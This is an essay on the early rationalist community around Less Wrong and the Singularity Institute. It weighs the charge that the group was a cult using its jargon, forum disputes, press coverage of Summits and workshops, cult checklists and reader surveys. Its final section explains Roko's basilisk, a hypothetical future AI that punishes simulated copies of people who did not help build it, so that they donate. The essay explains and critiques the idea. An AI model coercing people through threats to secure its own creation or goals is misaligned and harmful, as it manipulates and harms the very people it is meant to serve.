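| Map and territory | Your beliefs about the world, as opposed to the world itself | Alfred Korzybski, writing in 1931 |
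| Inferential distance | The number of steps between what a listener already knows and your point | New name |
| Ugh field | A subject you think about less and less because it is unpleasant | New name; "aversion" comes close |
| Fully general counterargument | An argument that would work equally well against any conclusion | New name |

Less Wrong users argued for years about whether they needed the new names. One was tired of hearing, always without examples, that the site invented words for existing ideas. Another then supplied examples, such as "manipulation" for "dark arts" and "reductio ad absurdum" for "fully general counterargument". The first user liked "manipulation" but rejected "reductio ad absurdum". A reductio shows that a particular claim leads to something absurd, whereas a fully general counterargument, such as "You only believe that because you want to", can be made against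 any claim. Philosophers had a closer match in saying that such an argument "proves too much".

In *Eliezer’s Sequences and Mainstream Academia*, Muehlhauser (2012), the institute's director, matched dozens of the essays to academic work that Yudkowsky had not cited. The essays on bias follow the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues. The solution to the problem of free will is standard compatibilism, the view that people can be free even if physics determines what they do. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had published much of the core of Yudkowsky's decision theory in 2003, apparently without Yudkowsky knowing. Muehlhauser thought that the missing references made Less Wrong's views look more parochial and the Sequences more original than they were, and left readers with no easy way to find the related research. He later added that most of the content was probably original nonetheless.

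He was right that people found it hard to tell. For the later *Jargon Survey*, 53 people sorted twelve terms by whether they came from academia, from Less Wrong and its offshoots, or from neither. On average they were wrong about 44% of the time, compared with 67% for random guessing. About half credited Less Wrong's circle with "motte and bailey", an academic's name for retreating from a bold claim to a modest one under attack. The "Chinese robber fallacy", a blogger's name for smearing a huge group with a list of true but unrepresentative cases, was credited to academia by about half. Only 19% knew that "map and territory" came from neither.

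### A million words of homework

One user counted 702 posts in the Sequences and 917,854 words, or 1.16 times the length of the King James Bible. At a fairly ordinary 250 words a minute, they would take about 61 hours to read, or an hour a day for two months, without the comments. A chart in University of Chicago Magazine gives 37 hours for Anthony Powell's *A Dance to the Music of Time*, which is about a million words long, but it assumes 450 words a minute. The speed-reading advice that goes with the chart makes an exception for mathematics and physics, and the Sequences include a long series on quantum mechanics.

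For a time, members told newcomers who wrote poor comments to come back when they had read the Sequences. By about 2011 the practice seemed to have stopped. In an informal poll from that time, all of the first 21 people to answer had read the Sequences. Eight read them while the essays were still appearing on Overcoming Bias, ten before opening a Less Wrong account and three after opening one. The pollster was late to add an option for people who hadn't read them, and put it in a different part of the page, so the poll probably missed some of those people.

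Members had sensible reasons for wanting others to do the reading. A discussion of uploading would not get far if the participants first had to argue about whether consciousness is physical. But one member also wanted the reading to deter cranks and the intellectually lazy. Another doubted that anyone who could not accept atheism as a starting point would cope with the rest of the site. A former believer replied that they had come for the practical research, ignored the remarks about religion, and lost their faith only later. The doubter thanked them for the correction.

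### The discussion of 2012

In 2012 a Less Wrong user called John_Maxwell noticed that Google suggested completing "less wrong c" and "singularity institute c" with "cult". He started a discussion on the site about why newcomers got this impression and whether it was driving away intelligent people. He also asked readers not to try the search themselves, in case they reinforced the suggestion.

Google's search suggestions were weak evidence of what the public thought. One reader pointed out that people checking whether they can trust a company often search for its name plus "scam", and are reassured when they find nothing. Google then suggests the phrase to others, who had suspected nothing but click out of curiosity. Some searchers may also have been looking for Yudkowsky's own essays about cults. Another reader found that the top suggestions after "less wrong" were "sequences", "harry potter"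 and "meetups".

The replies are better evidence because in many of them people described their own reactions. One commenter had found the site a week earlier and at first thought it looked very much like a cult. The impression faded as they read the essays and found reasoned arguments. The essays were the site's best answer to a charge they had helped provoke, but the commenter suspected that many people would leave before reading them.

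John_Maxwell thought the worst offender was Less Wrong's About page. It told newcomers that "some people consider the Sequences the most important work they have ever read", that thoughtful, relevant comments showing familiarity with the Sequences would generally get upvotes, and that many members believed in the qualities described in Yudkowsky's "Twelve Virtues of Rationality". Another page warned that little else on the site would make sense to anyone who had not read two particular sequences, which John_Maxwell thought was obviously false.

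Both pages were on a wiki, so he tried to rewrite the offending lines himself, but an editor called Grognor reverted each attempt. When another user suggested deleting the sentence about the virtues, John_Maxwell took it out. Vladimir_Nesov, who had written the sentence but did not like it, put it back, saying that two upvotes were not a consensus and that John_Maxwell should put the question to a proper vote. John_Maxwell replied that he didn't have much energy left to fight over every sentence. The dispute reads more like an ordinary wiki quarrel than an order from above, but the wording stayed up, and newcomers would have continued to see it.

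Grognor had already told John_Maxwell that he was "sick to death" of the topic and had become convinced that merely raising it did harm. Grognor thought the public had got the idea that the group was a cult from Yudkowsky's series of essays on how to avoid becoming one. One reader said that Grognor's tirade gave them a worse impression of the group than the polite post that provoked it, partly because he kept invoking Yudkowsky. Another replied that people call communities cults partly because the communities don't criticise themselves.

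A user called aaronsw blamed overconfidence. He said members held unusual views and did little to test them against outside opinion. His example was the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a measurement happens in some branch of reality. Yudkowsky had called it obviously true, and aaronsw thought he should try his argument on sceptical physicists. Yudkowsky answered that he had only explained a position that many physicists already held, and that they were the majority in some polls. Other users traced one such figure, 58%, to an unpublished survey cited in a book about immortality.

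### Whose goals should a teacher serve?

The most serious criticism in the discussion came from cousin_it, a regular who worked on some of the same decision theory problems as the institute. He thought the site was becoming more cultish because more and more of its readers believed they had a moral duty to devote their lives to building Friendly AI. He said that if he were Yudkowsky, he would have run away from the first such person he saw. Grognor agreed with him about a recent post of this kind.

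In cousin_it's view, teaching people to reason should help them achieve the goals they already have. If a student is young, impressionable or confused about what they want, the teacher should not take the chance to rewrite their goals. An anonymous commenter agreed, and thought it even worse if the students' new goal was to give all their money to the teacher's organisation.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had worked on decision theory with the institute's researchers, thought some rewriting of people's values was inevitable, because people want the approval of those around them and will change their goals a little to get it. He had once stayed at the institute's house for about a week for a workshop, and his values had shifted noticeably just from being around more altruistic people. Most, but not all, of the effect wore off after he left. He asked why the institute should have qualms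 about this, apart from the bad publicity. A later commenter replied that the difficulty of avoiding it was no defence, since cults also find it hard not to rewrite people's values.

Dai's experience suggests a way to tell persuasion from social pressure. People who change their minds because of a good argument should still find it good at home, but those who do so to please their hosts will tend to change back when they leave. By this standard, most of Dai's shift came from the company he was keeping. However, he was one thoughtful adult on a short visit, so his case is weak evidence about people who stayed for months.

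Nesov said that cousin_it had posed a false choice. People often act on urges rather than goals, and the goals they state may make little sense. A course can therefore correct general errors in reasoning without aiming at any particular goal, even if some students change their goals as a result. A student who realizes that their charity is ineffective may well switch to another without any teacher having manipulated them.

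But cousin_it had a good answer: if better reasoning leads people to support Friendly AI, it should also help them with ordinary things like their careers. If Less Wrong made many of its readers believers in Friendly AI but few of them more successful, it was probably teaching something other than reasoning. A sharper test would measure students' reasoning before and after the lessons, and check whether those who improve most are also the most likely to adopt the cause. If students convert at the same rate whether or not they improved, the lessons in reasoning probably did not convert them.

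The prolific Less Wrong writer Gwern Branwen pointed to a practical measure, the website PredictionBook, where people could record forecasts with probabilities and later see how often they had been right. If they were well calibrated, about 70% of the things they had called 70% likely would have happened. Gwern thought his own record showed skill and credited some of it to Less Wrong's ideas. This is evidence that the lessons could work, but it comes from one unusually diligent user and does not explain why other readers took up the cause.

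### "Phyg" and the case for exclusivity

Some LessWrong members wrote "phyg" instead of "cult" because, according to the site, they feared that their discussions of cults would make it rank highly in searches for the word. "Phyg" is "cult" in rot13, a simple cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet.

The trick was unlikely to change the suggestions John_Maxwell had noticed, because Google based them on people's searches, not on a website's contents. It also gave newcomers one more strange word to learn. One critic said that writing "phyg" was itself cultish, since it combined clique jargon with an attempt to mislead search engines about the site's contents. A defender replied that most organisations care about their image. In August 2012 an editor of the site's glossary asked on LessWrong's *Talk:Jargon* page how to define "phyg" without getting the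 page into the wrong Google index.

Another post from 2012 jokingly called for Less Wrong to become more "phygish". Its writer had a serious complaint that newcomers repeated mistakes the Sequences had already dealt with, and that regular users wasted time correcting them. The writer wanted members to insist more firmly that people read the essays and even agree with them "in a horrifying manner", and admired the strict moderation of the old SL4 mailing list. One suggestion was to separate a welcoming public site from a more exclusive place for discussion.

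The author, a committed member, also admitted to ignoring discussions that contradicted what the post called the site's "scriptures". The author explained that most such comments were uninformed and that it took too much work to find the intelligent critic who had read everything and still disagreed. The author called this obviously bad and acknowledged missing good material as a result.

### Shorthand or boundary

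Members usually defended their jargon as a way to avoid repeating long explanations, much as physicists and plumbers use their own terms. On a site where everyone has read about inferential distance, the phrase can replace a paragraph. Critics suspected that the vocabulary separated members from outsiders, because an outsider who wants to object has to learn it first, and members can dismiss anyone who hasn't. Jargon can have both effects, even if nobody intends the second.

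Some members were willing to translate the jargon for newcomers, which suggests it was mainly shorthand rather than a way to keep outsiders out. In April 2011 David Gerard, who also edited RationalWiki, a site that mocked Less Wrong, merged the glossary's scattered lists and added short definitions for beginners. Nobody objected. Another editor wanted to include ordinary philosophical terms like "deontology" (judging actions by rules) because newcomers who didn't know them were "excluded unnecessarily".

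Shorthand also requires people to have read the essays it refers to. In June 2012 a user complained that members often quoted the titles of essays whose arguments they no longer remembered. In "Politics is the Mind-Killer", Yudkowsky had advised writers to avoid gratuitous political examples, but users came to treat the title as a ban on posts about politics. The user also thought the site had mostly stopped absorbing outside ideas and had become a community for "studying the scrolls [Yudkowsky] left behind". The post scored 80 points, so many members were at least willing to hear the complaint.

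The comments under Muehlhauser's post offer better evidence of a boundary. A critic said that adding references would not cure the site's parochialism, because the trouble was its habit of declaring hard questions obviously settled. The critic's example was free will, on which philosophers were still divided, with only a slender majority being compatibilists. A defender answered with Newcomb's problem, which involves an extremely reliable predictor and two boxes. You may take a closed box alone or take both it and an open one containing $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million only if the predictor expected you to take it alone. Yudkowsky favoured taking one box, while most specialists in decision theory favoured taking both, so the defender saw no reason to give the specialists' opinions much weight. He said he would prefer the majority view of informed people who also had an IQ above 130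 and took one box.

By that rule, experts count only if they already agree with Less Wrong about something else. The defender stated the rule in plain English, however, and a group could use it to shut out criticism without any jargon.

How much critics had to read also depended on how members answered them. A critic told to "read the Sequences" faced about 61 hours of work. The average post is about 1,300 words long and takes five minutes to read, so at least one user recommended replying with a link to the relevant one. *PSA*, a later Less Wrong post, reports that seven of eight people polled who had read the essays said they worked when read out of order, even though the essays refer to one another constantly.

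An experiment could separate the two explanations better than the evidence above. Someone could write several sound criticisms of the institute, each in both Less Wrong's vocabulary and ordinary academic English, and post them at random under new names. The two versions should get similar votes and equally careful replies if the jargon was only shorthand, but the plain versions should do worse if it separated insiders from outsiders. Karnofsky's criticism of May 2012 is the closest thing to a natural experiment. Members welcomed it although he wrote it in ordinary language, but he was not a typical outsider.

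## Meetups, shared houses and conferences as visitors and reporters described them

Anyone could read Less Wrong's jargon online, but few outsiders met the people who used it until the institute's annual Singularity Summit began to attract the press. The reporters who went largely agree about what they saw but disagree about what it meant. Members thought some of them had come to mock.

### The Summits of 2009, 2010 and 2012

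The fourth Summit took place at the 92nd Street Y in New York in October 2009. In *Machine Intelligence*, a report for Forbes, Myers (2009) put the audience at more than 800 and the price of a weekend ticket at $498, and called the speakers "tech soothsayers". Scienceline's *The Singularity Summit Was Near; It Has Now Come and Gone* (2009) promised "crazy ideas about the future that may not be so crazy". A reader commenting on The New Atlantis's live coverage said the speakers talked about the Singularity just as certain Christians talk about the Rapture. The blogger agreed, but added that transhumanists wanted to bring it about themselves.

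The longest account of that weekend, Maisonneuve's *The Intelligent Universe*, came out in 2010 and was much more critical. Its writer saw a social movement with its own blogs and T-shirts, and graduate students waiting for photographs with their favourite neuroscientists. The writer also noticed that people talked about superhuman machines with a mixture of terror and delight. But every account describes much the same event, in which people paid to hear lectures by speakers such as the philosopher David Chalmers and the mathematician Stephen Wolfram, then went home. In Stark and Bainbridge's terms this was an audience cult, the loosest type of cult.

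Politics worried Maisonneuve's writer more than religion did. The institute's supporters argued that a machine with good values would not want to lose them, just as Gandhi would have refused a pill that made him a killer. When the writer described some ways that people and machines might do harm together, Vassar, the institute's president, dismissed them as anthropomorphism, the mistake of treating a machine as if it were human. The writer thought this inconsistent, since nothing could be more anthropomorphic than giving a machine human values. But the two positions are consistent, because one can deny that a machine will have human motives by default and still try to give it some.

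The writer also asked who would choose the values, which was a better question. To the writer, the likely candidates seemed to be Kurzweil, who advised the US military, and Thiel, whose views on immigration the writer detested. Neither was designing Friendly AI, but Kurzweil had joined the institute's board and Thiel was a major donor.

Jamais Cascio, a futurist who had spoken at the 2007 Summit, gave a critical talk that same weekend in the back room of a bar. He told Maisonneuve that many proponents of the Singularity "dislike being human". Ben Goertzel came close to proving his point when he said, in a hallway at the Summit, "I wouldn't hesitate to annihilate myself in favour of some amazing superbeing." The institute existed largely to stop a machine from replacing people, so Goertzel's remark, which out of context sounds like a line from a suicide cult, contradicted its purpose.

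The 2010 Summit in San Francisco opened with a reception in an apartment that Thiel had lent for the evening. The headline of The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds* includes the question of whether futurists are leading us towards "nerdocalypse". In the article, Vassar, the institute's president, says that either robots will kill "you and everyone you love" or you will live forever. The reporter noticed both a hint of mischief and some sincerity in this. Some of the apocalyptic tone therefore came from the institute itself.

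The speakers did not all share his view. Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist soon to be famous as a founder of the AI company DeepMind, told The Independent that he was not a singularitarian and found the idea "a bit Californian". He thought AI was so far from being dangerous that researchers needed to do much more work before they could properly analyse the dangers. Max More, the extropian philosopher, also declined the label, because he thought singularitarians relied on a single method of forecasting. The institute had given a platform to Hassabis, who thought its main worry was premature, and a group protecting a doctrine would have had good reason not to give him one.

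By 2012 a two-day pass to the Summit cost $795. Ben Popper covered that year's conference for The Verge, a technology site, under a headline that used the "rapture of the nerds" joke. Lifeboat Foundation's *Circa 2012* reprints a scene in which engineers from Google and IBM sit in a Masonic temple while Julia Galef shows them a picture of a dying android from *Blade Runner*. Galef was president of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which taught reasoning and was a sister organisation of the institute. She said science had shown that people are survival machines for their genes but still feel that their lives have meaning. According to the passage, the conference kept drifting towards such questions. But the programme also included Peter Norvig of Google on combining probability with logic and Daniel Kahneman on errors of judgement, and an account that began with either talk would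 have sounded much less like a religious service.

Popper wrote that most people at the Summit were there out of curiosity, but that the institute used fear to ask for support. He wrote that he didn't come away thinking it was "some kind of apocalyptic cult". A Less Wrong reader wondered how many people would remember the word "didn't" a week later. The reader also objected to the quotation of a first-time visitor who called Kurzweil's arrival on stage "a Jesus moment". The quotation is weak evidence about the institute, because it records one newcomer's excitement about a man whose forecasts Yudkowsky rejected.

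Other Summit attendees had less dramatic reactions. The counterculture writer R.U. Sirius told Popper at the end of the first day that it had been pretty interesting, and Popper agreed. Sirius then got stuck in traffic in Chinatown, where he watched old women inspecting vegetables and thought that programmers should not be allowed to impose their limited idea of humanity on everyone. Khan (2012), in *Singularity Summit 2012* on his science blog, looked forward to hearing the speakers and seeing friends from Berkeley's Less Wrong community. He had been to two earlier Summits, and at one of them he had a beer with Vernor Vinge but did not dare speak to him.

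### The New York Observer and the missing link

In 2012 the New York Observer ran a cover story about Less Wrong called *Faith, Hope, and Singularity*. It called Yudkowsky "messianic" and paid a lot of attention to members' private lives, including polyamory (having several partners with everyone's knowledge). One member complained that the reporter had come to a private party that had been announced on a semi-public mailing list, and had talked to people there without saying she was a reporter.

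Members disagreed about how bad the story was. One read it as friendly, and another told him he must be socially tone-deaf. A third thought that avoiding false statements was an incredible achievement for light journalism on such a subject. A member of the New York group said they were indeed silly people who enjoyed silly things such as cuddling in piles and did not much care about looking dignified. But a reader who knew the London and Edinburgh groups said the portrait was quite wrong for them, and that Berkeley and New York were unlike almost anywhere else. The Observer may therefore have described one party fairly accurately while giving a misleading picture of Less Wrong as a whole.

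The discussion began when a user called Malo posted a link to the story and asked whether it was accurate. Malo knew the groups in Toronto and Waterloo and thought it was not. Yudkowsky almost certainly removed the link, since the replies address him by name. He explained that "we consider this tabloid reporting" and that the site's policy was not to reward trolling with publicity or a better Google rank. He said he would not remove the link again if Malo restored it, but politely asked Malo not to.

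Several members objected. One, who had noticed that a newcomer joined the site because of the story, posted the address again in a comment. This member could not find the policy written down. Another said it would have been simpler to ask Malo first, since very few people would have refused and Malo, who apparently did some work for the institute, was especially unlikely to. Others saw nothing wrong with declining to promote a bad article. Malo eventually restored the link with a "nofollow" tag, a request that search engines ignore the link when they rank pages. Readers could still click on it.

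One hostile commenter thought Yudkowsky's talk of trolling was a pathetic excuse for hiding an embarrassment. The commenter wrote that if the real worry was members' morals, the group might have levels, as Scientology does, and hide the inner circle's behaviour from everyone else. The suspicion was understandable, because the leader of a site devoted to open argument had removed a link to criticism of himself, under a rule nobody could find, two years after deleting Roko's post.

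But the comparison with Scientology does not fit the members' own argument, since many of them wished that Yudkowsky would hide more. He had described his relationships in the author's notes to *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his popular online novel about a scientifically minded Harry. One reader asked why the public face of a charity would squander goodwill on a digression. A donor said he gave to the institute despite its members' "evangelical polyamory", which made it look more like a cult. Another member, who was not polyamorous and had never felt pressure to become so, would have expected a cult leader to be secretive and counted Yudkowsky's openness in his favour.

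The link dispute looks more like ordinary dislike of bad press. Yudkowsky left the discussion up, gave his reasons and let the poster overrule him. The final arrangement dealt with the worry about Google but would not have kept members from reading the story. His reference to "publicity" is harder to excuse, since the word refers to readers, not search engines.

A remark later in the discussion came closer to information control. One participant argued that people who had never been in a news story could not imagine how badly reporters distort things, and advised others to "read blogs by smart people, who usually don't lie" instead of newspapers. Members who followed this advice would have heard about the institute mostly from people sympathetic to it. Another participant replied that he had had an unpleasant experience of being reported on and thought he could correct for the distortion,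 but that even then he was less interested in visiting the American groups.

The hostile commenter also pointed to the story's passage on the institute's funding. According to *Faith, Hope, and Singularity*, Thiel's foundation had given the institute at least $1.1 million, more than four times as much as its next largest donor. The commenter suspected that Less Wrong's dislike of political argument might be meant to avoid offending Thiel. The story contains no evidence of that, but a charity that depends so heavily on one donor has a reason to keep him happy.

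### Sam Frank in Berkeley

Sam Frank, a left-wing editor who had been arrested at the Occupy Wall Street protests, visited the institute's office in the summer of 2013. His Harper's essay, *Come With Us If You Want to Live* (Frank, 2015), describes young men sprawled on beanbags among whiteboards covered with equations. Yudkowsky talked to him about probability and game theory for eight minutes. Then a college student came in with a copy of the Harry Potter novel and asked Yudkowsky to write "I am who I am" in it and sign it. The phrase is close to God's words to Moses from the burning bush, although the student may have meant the request as a joke.

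The next day Frank joined a CFAR workshop at a Berkeley inn. Classes took up about six hours a day, on subjects like habit training and Kahneman's research, and people kept talking late into the night. One of the founders wept during his closing speech as he thought of everyone in history who had wanted to understand their own minds but lacked the knowledge. Someone had stuck a note on the wall that read that other people thought like them and they were not alone. A Google scientist who shared Frank's room called the others the nicest people you could meet, but wondered whether effective, rational people would be there at all.

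The workshop had long days, tears and testimonies, which a reader looking for a cult could take as evidence of one, and Frank found it insular. He also described a real interest in new ideas, especially testable ones, and the joy of people who had met their peers after years of isolation. Many summer camps have similar features. It would be more worrying if participants later cut ties with old friends, for example, or gave away money they could not spare, but a weekend visit cannot show this.

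The grandest statements in the essay come from Vassar. He told Frank that only about one person in three thousand still had certain reasoning skills, and that his people ought to lead the way through an almost total change of culture between 2020 and 2035. This is much closer to a millenarian prophecy than anything Frank quotes from Yudkowsky, but by then Vassar had left the institute and was running a medical research company. Frank also describes Leverage Research, a separate nonprofit with a plan of nearly 300 steps that ended in an optimal world, and a self-improvement day at a mansion where some guests suggested that employers hire prostitutes for mathematicians. The institute ran neither. Describing all this as one social scene is fair, because the same people moved around in it, but a hurried reader could easily blame the institute for other people's plans.

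Frank answered some of his critics on Less Wrong. He said that he had not written the headlines, which included "Power and paranoia in Silicon Valley" on the cover, but knew readers would judge his intentions partly by them. He also said that editing had removed a lot, including a scene at a conventional start-up conference. He did not think the institute's circle was typical of Silicon Valley, and he expected that what seemed weird at first would seem more normal to readers who explored further, as it had to him after months of exposure. He was still struggling with the community's combination of elitism and concern for everyone.

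Frank also explained that by calling CFAR "overhygienic" he had meant that people there were too fastidious about their beliefs. One of its organisers had taken the word literally and indignantly defended asking forty people who shared food for four days to use hand sanitiser.

Some members thought Frank's essay was affectionate, and one called it the best article he had seen on the subculture. Another came close to calling it character assassination, because Frank had written that Yudkowsky grimaced as if not quite in control of his face. A defender of that view pointed out that a reporter could have done the same to Alan Turing, who had a stammer, yellow teeth and dirty fingernails. A writer can make someone look ridiculous in this way without saying anything false. But most of Frank's observations do not concern anyone's face, and it would be unfair to dismiss them because of this one.

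### Guests who came to look for a cult

Some people who stayed with the institute had wondered beforehand whether it was a cult. One attended its "minicamp", a short residential course in rationality, and came away 95% confident that it was not. The teachers agreed that people should learn to reason better, but they accepted that their methods might fail and were ready to try others. Nobody seemed to be blindly following orders. The visitor thought walking into a church was far more psychologically dangerous than walking into a Less Wrong meetup.

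The visitor said the remaining 5% covered possibilities such as being completely duped, staying too far from a secret inner circle to notice it, and not knowing what to look for. Another was that the institute wanted to be a cult and was "screwing it up". A guest's report of seeing people disagree is limited evidence, because a successful deception would also leave the guest reassured.

Another guest spent two weekends at the house where the institute housed its visiting fellows. People there were generally expected to have read most of the Sequences, including the essays on how groups turn into cults. They disagreed a lot, and tried to settle things by argument and evidence rather than adopt a party line. The guest knew of no belief that anyone had to profess, beyond taking the Singularity and the risk of human extinction seriously. Others would have wondered why anyone who didn't take them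 seriously was there.

Somebody had compared Singularitarians with Marxists on a whiteboard in the house. Both groups included many atheists and clever people, and both looked forward to a big happy event. The writer warned that Singularitarians could dismiss critics as irrational, just as Marxists used to dismiss theirs as counterrevolutionary. The guest had not seen anyone at the house do this. The board was apparently still up during one of the public meetups, so it does not seem to have been a secret.

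The guest also found people "pretty critical of Eliezer", but mostly about minor things, and partly because they were consciously trying not to assume he was right. That effort was healthy, but it suggests they felt a pull towards agreeing with him. Wei Dai felt a similar pull when his values shifted during a week at the institute's house. The guests' reports are good evidence that the institute tolerated argument around 2010, but they came from people who already liked the subject enough to visit.

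### Two checklists from 2010

In August 2010, in the comments on *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a Less Wrong user said that the Singularity movement did not fit any of the seven cult checklists on Wikipedia. He added that anti-cult campaigners had every incentive to write lists that caught as many groups as possible. A critic replied by going through two of the checklists, one by Eileen Barker, a British sociologist who studied new religions, and the other by the writer Shirley Harrison.

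The table lists the critic's evidence and the evidence in the replies. The marks in the last column come from weighing both sides, and are less severe than the critic's.

| List | Sign of a cult | Evidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barker | The group separates itself from society | Some people stayed with the institute, and some users worried about finding a partner who was rational enough | Partly met |
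| Barker | Members depend on the group for their view of reality | Many trusted conclusions of Yudkowsky's that they could not check | Partly met |
| Barker | Others make members' important decisions | Some took advice to sign up for cryonics, but most posters had not signed up | Not met |
| Barker | Nobody may discuss the line between "us" and "them" | Users scorned religion, but had debated it and admired the work of the religious game theorist Robert Aumann | Partly met |
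| Barker | The leader claims divine authority | The critic found no such claim | Not met |
| Barker | The group pursues one goal above all | The institute worked on making superhuman AI safe | Met |
| Harrison | The leader claims divinity or a mission from above | Yudkowsky thought he had a special mission, but not from any god | Partly met |
| Harrison | The group has revealed scriptures | Members told critics to read the Sequences, but also argued with the Sequences | Partly met |
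| Harrison | Recruiters deceive people | The critic found no deception | Not met |
| Harrison | The group controls members and alienates them from family and friends | Some felt superior to their families, or imagined a future without relatives who refused cryonics | Not met |
| Harrison | Leaders use mind control | The critic had only a half-joking remark that Yudkowsky shared his power so that others would see the world his way | Not met |
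| Harrison | Members work for little or nothing to enrich the leader | Volunteers helped the institute, which paid Yudkowsky a salary | Not met |
| Harrison | Leaders misuse money | The critic saw no sign of it | Not met |
| Harrison | "We are right and everyone else is wrong" | The critic answered "Very yes", but members disagreed with one another in public | Partly met |

The critic concluded that both lists would make Less Wrong a likely cult. A defender thought two to four of Barker's six signs applied, only one of them strongly, and two to six of Harrison's eight, none strongly. He called Less Wrong "probably not a cult". In the table, one sign is met, six are partly met and seven are not met. If a partly met sign counts as half, the total is four out of fourteen, but neither the critic nor the defender said what score would make a group a cult.

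Adding up the signs also ignores that some matter more than others. The group clearly met only one, devotion to a single goal, which a campaign against malaria would also meet. The signs it did not meet include deception, isolation from families, unpaid labour for the leader's profit, and theft, which are what make cults harmful. The six in between are mostly about how members saw themselves and outsiders. On the sign about a special mission, one user thought the institute compared itself to the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, when it should have seen itself as an early pioneer of a scientific field. Another joked that this gave the institute too much credit for humility.

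In the argument about money, the defender offered to give $50 to charity if Yudkowsky's salary was far above that of researchers at similar nonprofits. Somebody looked up the institute's tax form and found that it had paid him $88,610 in 2008, about 28% more than the median income of about $69,000 in the town where he lived. The defender had proposed a different comparison, but the salary was comfortable for California and not a fortune.

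### What readers believed in 2013

A survey is a better test of whether members thought alike than a party or a weekend at a house. Less Wrong surveyed its readers regularly, and Frank reports the results for 2013, when 1,636 people answered. Their average age was 27.4, almost 89% were men, and about 89% were atheists or agnostics. A quarter had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel.

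The survey asked which catastrophe was most likely to wipe out at least 90% of humanity before 2100. Unfriendly AI came third, after an engineered pandemic and environmental collapse and just ahead of nuclear war. It should have come first if readers had simply adopted the institute's opinions. The result is more striking because people who fill in a long survey are probably more committed than the average visitor.

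The readers were also politically mixed. Forty, about 2.4% of the total, called themselves reactionaries, and 42 supported Hanson's idea of letting betting markets choose policies. A member who complained about the word "libertarians" in the Harper's headline said that the site's surveys usually found that liberals were the largest group and that there were about as many socialists as libertarians. Someone else said that no journalist had ever commented on the near absence of ordinary conservatives, who make up about half of the American population. Readers were much more alike in religion, sex and age than in their fears or politics. Since many of them were probably atheists before they arrived, the survey cannot show how much the site made them alike.

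An average over all readers also reveals little about the inner circle, because it counts someone who dropped in for the essays on bias the same as someone who worked on decision theory in Berkeley. At the CFAR workshop, Frank met a student he had seen at the institute's office the day before. The student put the chance of getting through another century without an intelligence explosion at only about 30%, although part of him still thought this was crazy talk. Finding out whether belief rose with involvement would require comparing the answers of casual readers, regular writers, donors and staff. Even then, a difference could mean either that the institute persuaded people or that those who got involved already agreed with it.

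## RationalWiki and the deleted post known as Roko's basilisk

Many people who never went to a Summit or a meetup learned about Less Wrong from RationalWiki, a website where volunteers debunk pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Skeptics started it in 2007 in response to Conservapedia, an encyclopedia for conservative Christians, and its editors often write in a mocking tone. Less Wrong was an odd target for them, since its members were mostly atheists who also wanted people to reason better.

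### What the editors praised and attacked

RationalWiki's article *LessWrong*, as it stood in March 2021, called the site at its best "articulate, innovative, and thoughtful". It praised Yudkowsky's explanation of Bayes' theorem and the habit of tabooing vague words. It also noted that members cared unusually much about charity and that a good argument sometimes changed their minds.

RationalWiki's editors complained mainly that the community was insular, with its own jargon and settled opinions that often conflicted with science. They summed up the essays by saying, "The good bits are not original and the original bits are not good." The good bits were the ones on bias, which Muehlhauser had already traced to Kahneman. The bad ones included the series on quantum mechanics. The editors said that in it Yudkowsky presented the many-worlds interpretation as proven fact and then argued for his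 version of Bayesianism over empirical science.

They were right about his overconfidence. The charge about science is less fair, because Bayes' theorem is a rule for learning from evidence. Yudkowsky argued that when theories predict the same experimental results, people should prefer the simplest one without waiting for a test that might never come. A physicist can reject that argument without concluding that Yudkowsky had given up on experiments.

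The editors also said that Silicon Valley libertarianism was the default view on the site and was treated there as apolitical. The site's own surveys usually found more liberals than libertarians, which counts against this claim. The editors also suggested that people who had struggled through the Sequences persuaded themselves that anything so long must be good. That is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

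RationalWiki was milder on the cult question than its reputation suggests. It held that the appearance of a cult had faded but the like-mindedness remained. It called the basilisk affair the most prominent criticism of Less Wrong and said the affair's absurdities "beggar belief".

### Roko's argument

Roko was a prolific and respected writer on Less Wrong and, according to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, an intern at the institute. On 22 July 2010 he wrote about how hard it was to give everything to the cause without feeling guilty about neglecting loved ones, and said that some donors' partners had threatened to leave them over the money. The next day he proposed a remedy in a second post, which was dense and full of jargon. The part that became notorious is only a few sentences long.

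Roko assumed that the institute would succeed. Humanity would build a Friendly AI to carry out its "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. The argument then goes like this:

1. About 150,000 people die every day, and the AI could save them. It would therefore want people to have built it as early as possible.
2. It can't change the past, but people in the past can think about what it will do. If they expect it to punish those who hold back, some of them will give more.
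3. So it might punish people who knew about existential risk but gave less than all their disposable income. If they were already dead, it could simulate copies of them and punish the copies.
4. A threat only influences people who have thought of it, so the AI would have more reason to punish them than anyone else.

People who had ignored the problem could therefore expect "a world of fun and plenty", while perhaps half of those working on it, the less generous half, would get a living hell. Reading the post put the reader among those at risk. Another user compared the post to a 1988 story by David Langford about an image, called a basilisk, that destroys the mind of anyone who looks at it. In early 2011 the regular user cousin_it named the argument "Roko's basilisk".

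Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI with those goals, and he did not mean his post as an appeal for money. When a commenter said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko answered that he was on the mob's side. He recommended lottery tickets to donors who were already worried. If many-worlds is true, some version of the buyer wins, and Roko thought a firm promise to donate the winnings would satisfy the AI. Somebody asked whether he was really doing this, and he said "sure".

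### Why the threat doesn't work

Most people who hear the argument object to the third step. Once the AI exists, the donations have either happened or not, so torturing anyone would use up resources for no gain. Less Wrong members raised this objection in 2010, according to *Roko's basilisk*, the community's own account on the Alignment Forum wiki.

Roko had an answer of sorts, which came from Yudkowsky's work on decision theory. In a simple game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $10 each, and if both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does ($15 rather than $10, or $1 rather than nothing), so under the standard theory you should defect. But if the other player is an exact copy of you, you will both make the same choice and get either $10 or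 $1 each. Cooperating is then better, even though neither copy can affect the other.

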